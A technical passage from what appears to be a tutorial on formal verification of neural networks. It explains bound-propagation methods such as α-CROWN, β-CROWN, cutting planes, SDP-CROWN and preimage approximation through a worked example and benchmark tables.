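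If the bounds l and u stay fixed for every hidden neuron, the best slopes give the same bound as solving the linear program exactly. Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, but Xu and colleagues report that it is one or two orders of magnitude faster than a linear-programming solver because it runs on a GPU.

The slopes also matter in the passes that start from hidden neurons, because they affect each neuron's l and u and therefore the lines around its ReLU. Suppose we extend the network in the running example to compute ReLU(z3) − z3, which is always 0 because z3 is never negative. With slope 1 in its lower-bound pass, z3 has the bounds [−2, 3], so its ReLU counts as unstable and gets the upper line 0.6·z3 + 1.2. The difference is then at most 1.2 − 0.4·z3, which gives an upper bound of 1.2. A linear-programming solver that starts from the bounds [−2, 3] also gets 1.2. But if we change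 the slope in z3's own pass to 0, its bounds become [0, 3], which makes the ReLU stable and the upper bound 0.

A linear program can't update the hidden bounds l and u while it optimizes, because they appear in the upper line of the relaxation and making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN can update them, and in a test by Xu and colleagues it soon produced tighter bounds than a linear program that used the initial hidden bounds.

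Ideally, each hidden neuron would have its own slopes for all the unstable neurons before it, but a network with L layers of d neurons would then need on the order of L²·d² slopes. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore let all neurons in a layer share one set, which reduces the number to order L²·d. Sharing can loosen the bounds, but they remain sound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

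The triangle that Wong and Kolter put around an unstable ReLU is the smallest convex region that contains its graph between l and u. A method that relaxes neurons one at a time therefore can't give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses all these triangles, with every hidden l and u also computed by linear programs. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that even the dual of the original problem, with the ReLUs left exact, gives the same bound.

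α-CROWN obeys this limit as well. The linear program that it overtook had looser hidden bounds than the one that defines the barrier.

To measure how much the barrier matters, Salman and colleagues solved the full set of linear programs on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results at ε = 0.1 for two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first column of figures is the error that a PGD attack found, and the others are verified errors.

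| Training | PGD attack | Exact solver, one hour per image | Linear programs at the barrier | Wong and Kolter's backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proves that the true error is at most 34.37%, so at least 27 points of the 61.59% bound come from the relaxation. The extra computation improved on the simple backward pass by only ten points. The barrier accounts for less than three points on the second network, whose training had adapted it to this kind of bound.

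The same group also tested networks with ordinary or adversarial training on ten MNIST images. The smallest harmful ε that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the largest ε that the linear programs could certify. Part of that gap may be due to harmful inputs that PGD missed.

The running example shows where the loss occurs. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both z1 and z2 are 1, and the triangles allow h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 1.5, which add up to 3 instead of 2. A joint relaxation bounds the sum directly. The sum h1 + h2 is a convex function of the inputs, so a linear function that lies above it at the four corners of the square lies above it everywhere. At the corners, the sum is 2 where x1 = 1 and 0 where x1 = −1. This gives

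h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 = 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 1

The two separate upper lines add up to 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 2, which is exactly 1 looser than the joint constraint. The joint constraint gives a margin of at least 1.5 − x1, and therefore at least 0.5, which proves the property.

Several verifiers derive such constraints for groups of neurons in larger networks. On a small convolutional MNIST network, Wang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 15.8% for CROWN, compared with 34.7% for kPoly, 43.6% for OptC2V and 59.8% for PRIMA, which all use joint relaxations. Attacks showed that the certified accuracy could be at most 73.2%. The joint relaxations closed much of the gap between CROWN and that limit here, but they took between 42 and 477 seconds per image, compared with 3 for CROWN.

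### Branch and bound

Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting an unstable neuron into two cases, "on" and "off". That neuron's ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. If the bound on the margin is positive in a case, the verifier discards that case. Otherwise, it splits another neuron within the case. The property holds if every case ends with a positive bound.

In the running example, we start by splitting z1:

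- **Neuron 1 off.** Now h1 = 0 and m = 2.5 − h2. The upper line for h2 gives m ≥ 1.5 − 0.5·(x1 − x2), which is at least 0.5. This case needs no further splitting.
- **Neuron 1 on.** Now h1 = z1, and the upper line for h2 gives m ≥ 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. The minimum is −0.5, so we split z2 as well.
  - **Neuron 2 on.** Now m = 2.5 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.5.
  - **Neuron 2 off.** Now m = 2.5 − x1 − x2, which is at least 0.5.

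All three final cases have a margin of at least 0.5, which proves the property. This is one fewer case than listing every on-off pattern took, and in larger networks this kind of saving determines whether a proof is possible.

The number of cases depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits first. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Another rule, filtered smart branching, uses similar estimates to choose a few candidates, runs bound propagation for each and picks the one that improves the bound most. On one CIFAR-10 network, switching from the first rule to the second reduced the number of cases Wang and colleagues needed per property from 510,000 to about 208,000. Verifiers can also split the input ranges, which works well for networks with a handful of inputs, such as the collision-avoidance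 networks. However, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method is unsuitable for images.

### How β brings the assumptions into the backward pass

In the running example, we used the assumption "neuron 1 is on" only to replace h1 with z1. We then minimised over the whole square, including inputs where z1 is negative and the assumption fails. That caused no problem there, but it often does. Take f = ReLU(z) − z/2 again, in the case z ≥ 0. The ReLU is now z, so f = z/2, and the backward pass finds a minimum of −1 at x1 = x2 = −1. But z = −2 at that input, so it lies outside the case.

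Lagrange duality, the standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty, corrects this. Choose a number β ≥ 0 and subtract β·z from f. Wherever z ≥ 0, this can only lower the function, so a lower bound on f − β·z is also a lower bound on f in this case:

- f ≥ z/2 − β·z
- = (0.5 − β)·z
- ≥ −2·|0.5 − β|

With β = 0, we get the old bound of −1. With β = 0.5, we get 0, which is exact.

The general derivation has two steps. Suppose we want the minimum of f over the perturbation set subject to z ≥ 0. If we let β grow without limit, f − β·z rises to infinity wherever z is negative, while β = 0 is the best choice wherever z is positive. The constrained minimum therefore equals

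min over x of ( max over β ≥ 0 of f(x) − β·z(x) )

Exchanging the minimum and the maximum can only lower the result, so

constrained minimum ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of ( min over x of f(x) − β·z(x) )

The inner minimum is an ordinary backward bound without constraints. If we assume the neuron is off, z is at most 0, so we add β·z instead of subtracting it.

In the matrix form of the algorithm, β adds one term. When the pass crosses a ReLU layer, the coefficient matrix becomes

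M = A⁺·L + A⁻·U + B·S

where B has the same shape as A and contains the split multipliers, and S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron assumed on, +1 for each neuron assumed off and 0 for all others. The rest of the pass is unchanged. The verifier adjusts α and β together by gradient ascent, and any β ≥ 0 is sound. Wang and colleagues proved that, with hidden bounds fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes all the split constraints.

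Split multipliers also rule out impossible cases. Suppose one neuron receives z and another receives z + 1. No input turns the first on and the second off, because z would have to be at least 0 and at most −1. Xu and colleagues proved that a search which ignores such conflicts is incomplete, meaning it can split every neuron and still fail to settle the property. Their tool therefore called a linear-programming solver when this happened. With split multipliers, we subtract β·z for the first neuron and add β·(z + 1) for the second, which raises the bound by β. Since β can be as large as we like, the bound eventually becomes positive and the verifier discards the case.

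The table compares average times per property on three CIFAR-10 networks and gives the share of properties that each method failed to settle within an hour. Every method listed uses branch and bound.

| How each case is bounded | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| α-CROWN, with occasional linear programs | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
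| β-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 6 s (0%) |

Some of β-CROWN's speedup comes from choosing better neurons to split. With the same BaBSR splitting rule as the linear-programming method, it took 226 seconds on the base network, still about a tenth of that method's time. It examined about 500 times as many cases on average, so it is faster because it bounds each case extremely quickly.

The gains in certified accuracy were also large by the standards of 2021. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3, CROWN alone certified 1.0% of the images and PRIMA certified 44.5%. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that needs more computation, certified 43.4% and took over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image, and the upper limit found by attacks was 76.5%. Later methods have improved on these figures.

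### Cutting planes

Splitting has to repeat work in many cases, and a well-chosen extra constraint can make some of the splits unnecessary. For an unstable neuron, let s be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, two inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≤ u·s and h ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

The constraints force h = z when s = 1 and h = 0 when s = 0. An optimization problem with binary variables like s is called a mixed-integer program. If we let s take any value between 0 and 1, the largest h that satisfies both inequalities lies on the triangle's upper line, so we get the triangle relaxation again.

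A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every genuine solution with s equal to 0 or 1 satisfies, but that excludes some of the in-between solutions. In the running example, h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is a cut. It enters the backward pass in the same way as a split assumption. We choose a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and add γ·(h1 + h2 − 2), which is never positive, to the margin:

m ≥ 2.5 − h1 − h2 + γ·(h1 + h2 − 2)

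With γ = 1, the neurons cancel and the bound is 0.5, without any splitting.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which extends the backward pass to arbitrary cuts. A cut may combine neurons from any layers, before or after their ReLUs, as well as the on-off variables s, whereas joint relaxations usually cover only a few neurons in one layer or two adjacent ones.

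GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs. The solver runs on CPUs with branching switched off, while branch and bound runs on the GPU and adds new cuts as they arrive. If none arrive, the method behaves like β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN also changes the search order to take the easiest cases first, because the hard ones benefit from the stronger cuts available later.

On the three CIFAR-10 networks from the table, GCP-CROWN settled every property in an average of three to four seconds. On a harder set of 30 properties, three of which attacks had already shown to be false, it proved at least 22, while the best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11.

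A general-purpose solver may find no cuts in time for a large network. BICCOS, the method of Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtains them from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property in the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any remaining counterexample must then have at least one of them on, which gives the cut

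s1 + s3 ≥ 1

This does exclude real inputs, but only ones for which the proof is already complete.

Such a cut doesn't tighten the bounds if it is used unchanged. If the search split neuron 1 first, every case on the other side already assumes that neuron 1 is on, so s1 = 1 and the inequality holds automatically. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the assumptions that contributed least to the bound and running the backward pass again. If neuron 3 being off is enough to prove the property, the cut becomes s3 ≥ 1, which requires neuron 3 to be on. This helps in every case where the search hasn't split neuron 3 yet. BICCOS keeps dropping assumptions until the proof fails. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow search trees that start with different neurons, because a cut from one tree is valid in all the others.

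On the MNIST network where β-CROWN had certified 70.5% in 2021, BICCOS reached 75.5%, one percentage point below the upper bound found by attacks. The gains were smaller on networks with 14 to 32 million parameters. BICCOS proved 125 properties in a CIFAR-100 set, compared with 119 for β-CROWN, and 140 in a Tiny ImageNet set, compared with 135. GCP-CROWN's solver-generated cuts gave no improvement on either set.

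Clip-and-Verify, a method from 2025, uses linear constraints to shrink the set of inputs that a case has to cover, and to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. In the running example, if both neurons are on, then x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Adding these gives x1 ≥ 0, so we can remove the left half of the square from this case. The lower bound on z3 = 2·x1 then rises from −2 to 0. (A requirement on the network's output can supply such constraints too.)

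Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, group this kind of domain clipping with branch-and-bound and cutting planes. They note that all three typically work less well as the perturbation radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and the relaxations get looser.

### Perturbations measured by Euclidean distance

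The experiments so far allowed each pixel to change by up to ε. If the attacker can instead move the input by a straight-line distance of up to ρ, the perturbation set is a ball. The last step of the backward pass handles a ball exactly, but the lines that bound the ReLUs do not. The verifier draws these lines using a separate interval for each neuron, so they must hold on an entire box around the true set. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

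Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate the problem with f = −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) on the disc of radius 1. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU has the upper line 0.5·x + 0.5, and

f ≥ −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1

We already know that ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, so the exact value is

f = −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 0.5·(|x1| + |x2|)

On the square, |x1| + |x2| can reach 2, so the constant is −1. On the disc it can't exceed √2, so the constant can rise to about −0.71. This improves the lower bound on f from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the true minimum of f on the disc.

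SDP-CROWN makes this correction at every layer: it keeps the slopes from α-CROWN and computes a better constant. Take a single ReLU layer applied to a ball with centre x0 and radius ρ. Let a be the coefficients of the ReLU outputs and g the slopes. For any λ > 0,

a·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x − ½·( λ·(ρ² − ‖x0‖²) + ‖φ‖² / λ )

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length and the entries of φ are

φi = min(ai − gi − λ·x0i, gi + λ·x0i, 0)

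The number λ is another multiplier, for the constraint that x lies in the ball. With this constraint added as a penalty, each coordinate contributes a separate quadratic, and φ comes from minimising these one by one. In the example, both entries of φ are −0.5, and the best λ is about 0.71, which gives the constant −0.71.

Chiu and colleagues derived the formula from semidefinite programming, which can represent dependencies between all pairs of neurons in a layer. A full semidefinite method needs on the order of n² variables for a layer of n neurons, and its running time grows with the cube of n, whereas SDP-CROWN needs only one extra parameter per layer. For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, they proved that their constant is the best possible for the given slopes and can be up to √n times smaller in magnitude than the usual one.

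On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons at ρ = 8/255, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images, BICCOS 6% and SDP-CROWN 63.5%. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%. Even a crude calculation certified 47.5%. It limits how far the margin can move by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. But the researchers had trained all their test networks to keep this product small, which favours methods that track distances.

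Without such training, SDP-CROWN loses much of its advantage. A layer's weights turn a ball into an ellipsoid whose axes generally don't line up with the neurons. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another whose axes do line up, which can be far larger. Suppose the inputs lie in the disc of radius 1 and two neurons compute

z1 = x1 + 0.1·x2 and z2 = x1 − 0.1·x2

The two values never differ by more than 0.2, so the possible pairs form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN encloses them in a disc of radius √2, which includes z1 = 1 and z2 = −1, a difference of 2. The disc is ten times as wide as the ellipse in the ellipse's narrow direction. Chiu and colleagues (2026) call this enlargement geometric loss.

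A new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, removes the loss by keeping the relation z = W·x + b as a constraint, with x in the set carried over from the previous layer. This describes the first layer's pre-activation values exactly. In later layers, the weights add no geometric loss, but errors from earlier layers remain. The method also optimises the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN, because slopes chosen for a box may work poorly for the smaller set.

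With a tilted ellipsoid, the coordinates no longer separate. An exact solution would require limiting the largest eigenvalue of a big matrix built from W, which again means solving a computationally demanding semidefinite program. The method instead bounds that eigenvalue by the matrix's largest row sum, taken with absolute values off the diagonal. Adjustable scaling factors make this bound tighter. In convolutional layers, most of the matrix's entries are zero, so a GPU can compute the sums quickly.

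The following table gives certified accuracy on five networks trained without controlling how much their layers stretch distances. "Small" and "A" are convolutional architectures, and the two rows for A are separately trained networks.

| Network and radius | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary training, 0.15 | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
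| MNIST, small, adversarial training, 0.25 | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary training, 8/255 | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, A, adversarial training, 32/255 | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, A, adversarial training, 32/255 | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

The affine-image method improves on the best earlier method for each network by 17 to 57.5 percentage points without branch and bound and by 27 to 63.5 with it. On the networks trained to limit stretching, where the old enclosures were already fairly tight, it improves on SDP-CROWN by only 2 to 11.5 points without branch and bound. It is also slower. On the first CIFAR-10 network of type A, the average time per image was 8 seconds with SDP-CROWN, 25 with the affine-image method, and 49 when branch and bound was added.

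## Can a requirement on the output narrow the neurons before it?

So far, "backward" has described the order of the calculation, and only the set of allowed inputs has limited a neuron's value. A requirement on the output can also limit the earlier neurons, because many of their values become impossible if we consider only inputs whose output meets the requirement. The split multiplier β used an assumption about a hidden neuron in a similar way.

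The preimage of an output requirement is the set of all allowed inputs whose outputs meet it. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced INVPROP, which computes an over-approximation, a region that contains the whole preimage but may also contain other inputs. If a network steers a vehicle and the requirement is "the next position is inside the obstacle", every state outside the region is safe for that step. Computing the exact preimage is generally intractable. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

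### Narrowing the running example

Suppose we require z3 ≥ 2. The backward pass gave z3 ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 must be at least 0. We can now discard the left half of the square and start again. On the remaining half, z1 and z2 lie in [−1, 2] instead of [−2, 2], so their upper lines drop to (2/3)·(z + 1). Adding the two lines gives z3 ≤ (4/3)·x1 + 4/3, and this can reach 2 only if x1 is at least 0.5. Further passes continue in the same way:

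| Pass | Range of x1 | Range of z1 and z2 | Upper bound on z3 | x1 must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | x1 + 2 | 0 |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | (4/3)·x1 + 4/3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 1.6·x1 + 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | [0.75, 1] | [−0.25, 2] | (16/9)·x1 + 4/9 | 0.875 |

Each pass halves the distance to the exact answer, the edge x1 = 1. The range of x2 never shrinks, and it shouldn't, because z3 equals 2 at every point on that edge.

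### A multiplier on the output constraint

INVPROP can bound the preimage along any direction in the input space. For a chosen vector c, it finds a lower bound on c·x that holds for every x in the preimage. The preimage therefore lies on one side of a straight boundary, and bounds in several directions together enclose it in a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

To find the bound, write the requirement as g(x) ≤ 0, which is 2 − z3 ≤ 0 in the example. As with a cutting plane, we choose a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and add γ·g(x) to the quantity we want to bound. The added term is never positive inside the preimage, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on c·x there. For x1, this gives:

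- x1 + γ·(2 − z3)
- ≥ x1 + γ·(2 − (x1 + 2))
- = (1 − γ)·x1

With γ = 0 the lower bound is −1, which we already knew. With γ = 1 it is 0, as in the first pass of the table.

The same method applies to hidden neurons. For z1, the sum z1 + γ·(2 − z3) is at least x1 + x2 − γ·x1. With γ = 1 this is x2, so the lower bound on z1 rises from −2 to −1. The backward pass starts at the output with the coefficient −γ and adds z1 when it reaches the first layer, whereas an ordinary pass for z1 starts at z1 and doesn't involve z3. Kotha and colleagues point out that the sum is the output of the original network with an extra connection from the neuron's layer straight to the end, so existing verifiers can bound it. Every γ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent adjusts γ together with the slopes α. Setting γ to 0 recovers ordinary bound propagation.

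### Why one sweep is not enough

Without an output constraint, a neuron's bounds depend only on earlier layers, so a verifier can compute them in one pass from input to output. An output constraint makes them depend on later layers too, so INVPROP starts with quickly computed bounds for every neuron, tightens them from the last hidden layer back to the input, and repeats the sweep as long as the result improves.

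Combining the input range with the output requirement can narrow a neuron's range much more than applying each separately. For example, suppose x lies in [−2, 2] and the output of a small network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), must lie between 1 and 1.02. The input range alone limits the first neuron's input, x, to [−2, 2]. The output requirement alone, ignoring the link between the two neurons, gives only an upper limit of 1.02, because neither ReLU can be negative. But if x is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is below 1, which violates the requirement. So x is at least 0, the output is 2x + 1, and x is at most 0.01. The range [0, 0.01] is about 300 times narrower than [−2, 1.02], the overlap of the two separate ranges.

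In a control problem that Kotha and colleagues studied, repeated sweeps shrank the intervals of one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the final region by four orders of magnitude. They also note that the work of refining every hidden layer this way grows with the square of the network's depth. But the bounds on hidden neurons don't depend on the direction c, so a verifier can compute them once and reuse them for every side of the region.

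### Unsafe states and unfamiliar inputs

In the control problem, a small network set the acceleration of a system described by a position and a velocity. To find which states lead into an obstacle up to ten steps later, Kotha and colleagues chained copies of the controller and the equations of motion into one deep network. They enclosed each preimage with 40 straight lines at evenly spaced angles and estimated volumes from a million sampled states. ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method available, took 43 seconds and produced a region about 4,021 times as large as the true preimage. INVPROP took 18 seconds and its region was 1.46 times as large, even though only ReBreach-LP split the input range.

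They also tested a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. ReBreach-LP took 662 seconds with 15,625 partitions and returned a region with a volume of 0.064, while INVPROP took 214 seconds without partitions and returned a volume of 0.0000249. (The paper gives the improvement as 257 times, but these two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570.)

Another experiment tested whether a network gives confident answers where it shouldn't, on inputs unlike its training data. The network classified points in a plane into two clusters and had a third output for "neither", trained on random points far from both. The researchers enclosed all inputs for which either cluster score exceeds the third score. This condition depends on the larger of the two cluster scores, which is not linear but equals ReLU(y1 − y2) + y2, so one more ReLU layer can compute it.

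| Method | Region's size relative to the true set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixed-integer solver, no splitting | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP, no splitting | 4.39 | 4 s |
| INVPROP, input square split into four | 1.14 | 12 s |

Splitting gives a tighter region here than even the exact solver because the true set is not convex, and a single convex region has to cover its gaps. The network provably assigns every point outside the region to "neither". This is a proof of concept in two dimensions, and the researchers doubt that splitting the input range would scale to many more dimensions. For inputs with many coordinates, they recommend enclosing the preimage in a box, which needs only two boundaries per coordinate.

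### Assuming that a counterexample exists

An ordinary robustness proof has no output requirement, but we can supply one by assuming the opposite of what we want to prove, namely that some input makes the margin m zero or negative. If that assumption leaves no possible inputs, the property holds.

In the running example, m = 2.5 − z3, so a counterexample needs z3 ≥ 2.5. The first pass gave z3 ≤ x1 + 2, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5. On that range, the third row of the table gives z3 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so no counterexample exists and the property holds. This proof gets past the convex relaxation barrier without splitting any neurons, because its bounds on z1 and z2 need to hold only for possible counterexamples.

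The assumption about the output helps only when we use it to narrow the bounds on the inputs or hidden neurons and then bound the margin m again. If we keep those earlier bounds fixed and add γ·m to m, we get (1 + γ)·m, whose lower bound has the same sign as before.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) used this idea in DeepSRGR, which they presented in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*. The tool runs DeepPoly, adds the assumption "the property fails" to the resulting inequalities, solves linear programs for tighter bounds on the inputs and the unstable neurons, and then runs DeepPoly again. Kotha and colleagues replaced the linear programs with INVPROP inside α,β-CROWN and repeated the MNIST tests, with 50 images per network. The table shows how many images each tool proved robust and its average time.

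| Network (layers × neurons) | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
| 6 × 100 | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 × 200 | 31 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

INVPROP helped α,β-CROWN, already a strong verifier, prove zero to three more images per network. On the 6 × 200 network, DeepSRGR was much slower but proved two more images than α,β-CROWN alone and one more than α,β-CROWN with INVPROP. Both α,β-CROWN versions had a limit of five minutes per image, while Yang and colleagues reported no time limit for DeepSRGR.

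The largest test used an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons. Of 464 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 348 almost immediately and 48 of the remaining 116 within five minutes each. Applying INVPROP to the last two hidden layers settled six more. A counterexample in this benchmark must satisfy several output conditions at once, and assuming all of them narrows the hidden neurons' possible values more than assuming only one would.

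### Reusing the constraint during branch and bound

Clipping, which removed half of the square when both neurons were on, can use the same assumption in every case that branch and bound examines. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) starts from the linear function that the backward pass has already produced. In the running example, this function gives the bound m ≥ 0.5 − x1, which proves the property wherever x1 is below 0.5, so only the rest of the square needs more work. A verifier would normally keep only the function's minimum, −0.5, and discard the function.

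The faster version of the method shrinks the input box one coordinate at a time. It sets the other coordinates to their most favourable values, which gives the new limit directly. It then recomputes the bounds of the hidden neurons from stored linear functions instead of running new backward passes. For one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case instead of 10. The full version also tightens selected hidden neurons directly, with a multiplier for each constraint. If there is only one constraint, sorting a list of candidate values gives the exact best multiplier.

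The table shows how many cases each version examined on three competition benchmarks, which cover the stability of neural controllers, aircraft collision avoidance, and neural components of computer systems.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, cheaper version | Cases, full version | Time, cheaper version | Time, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 99 s | 84 s |
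| Collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 151 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Fewer cases don't always mean a faster proof, since the full version spends longer on each one, but it does save time on hard problems. For the larger of two quadrotor stability problems, it finished in about 29 hours, while neither the version that does less computation per case nor α,β-CROWN without clipping finished within three days.

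Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, get a similar effect from a forward method. They describe each set as a zonotope, which means writing every value as a constant plus a weighted sum of factors between −1 and 1. Each ReLU adds a new factor for its error, and the input's own factors stay in the expression. In the running example, lines of slope 0.5 give

z3 = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

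where e1 and e2 are the error factors. Requiring z3 ≥ 2 gives x1 ≥ 0, exactly as in the first backward pass. Repeating this step cut the average number of cases by 59.6% on the collision-avoidance benchmark and by 65.3% on one for sentence classifiers. On the second benchmark, it also raised the share of solved problems from 80.8% to 89.2%, although α,β-CROWN had solved all of them in the 2024 competition. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same refinement, combined with splitting, to enclose the points where a network's output is zero.

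### Approximating the preimage from inside

An over-approximation can prove that inputs outside it do not meet the requirement, but it does not establish whether inputs inside it do. An under-approximation is a region in which every input meets the requirement, and the backward pass's lower function gives one. With slope 1, z3 is at least 2·x1, so every input with x1 ≥ 0.5 satisfies z3 ≥ 1. That region covers 25% of the square, and the exact preimage covers 31.25%. The upper function, x1 + 2, does not rule out any inputs on the first pass.

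*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both inner and outer regions. It repeatedly splits the domain and adjusts the slopes to make the inner region as large as possible or the outer one as small as possible, and it can stop at any time with a valid answer. In a control system, a starting state outside the outer region is proven to avoid the target, and one inside the inner region is proven to reach it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes states that may reach a target from states that must.

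*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP that handles small images. In one test, an attacker could repaint a rectangular patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on a traffic-sign image. The goal was to find an inner region covering at least 90% of the patches that leave the classification unchanged. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 did this in 85% of cases on a fully connected network and 70% on a convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for PREMAP. Every input in the inner region is guaranteed to be classified correctly, but the region's coverage is estimated from random samples.

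After splitting a neuron, PREMAP2 also tightens the bounds of earlier layers. When Björklund and colleagues switched this tightening off, the results changed little, because the extra computation had offset part of the gain. Better choices of which neuron to split mattered more. They also reran the two-cluster example from INVPROP. Using only a CPU, PREMAP2 took 2.9 seconds to find an outer region at most 1.1 times the size of the true set, and 6.9 seconds to find an inner region covering 90% of that set. Points in the inner region certainly count as familiar, which INVPROP could not establish.

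Other recent work either gives up proof or restricts the type of network. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) use randomised decision trees to propose candidate regions and attach statistical guarantees to them. In *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) design a predictor whose preimages are easy to write down. Its output is the smallest of several terms, each of which grows with distance from its own centre. The inputs with an output below a chosen level therefore form a union of ellipsoids, and the size of each can be found with a one-dimensional calculation. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that such predictors can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain. The preimage is exact for the trained predictor, though not necessarily for the real process it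 imitates, and the method can't analyse an already trained network of the usual form.

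## What does the backward pass cost, and how large a network can it handle?

Backward bound propagation takes far more computation than IBP, because each hidden layer after the first needs its own backward pass. The size of network a verifier can handle also depends on the property it has to prove, as the competition results below show.

### Counting the multiplications

Suppose a network has L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n inputs. An ordinary pass multiplies a vector by L matrices of size n × n, which takes L·n² multiplications. A backward pass that bounds a whole layer carries a matrix of coefficients with one row for each neuron in that layer. Each step towards the input multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications, and a pass from layer k needs k − 1 such steps. With separate passes for the lower and upper bounds, the total for all hidden layers is

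2·n³·(1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) = n³·L·(L − 1)

Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the work, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. The table gives approximate counts for ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and nine rival classes.

| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pass | 10 million |
| IBP | 20 million |
| IBP for the hidden neurons, one backward pass for the margins | 110 million |
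| CROWN | 90 billion |
| α-CROWN with 20 updates of all slopes | more than 1.8 trillion |

The cost of linear programming has no equally simple formula. In this example, a verifier would have to solve 18,000 linear programs to bound the hidden neurons from the second layer on, two for each neuron (one for the lower bound and one for the upper). A backward pass bounds a whole layer with a few matrix products.

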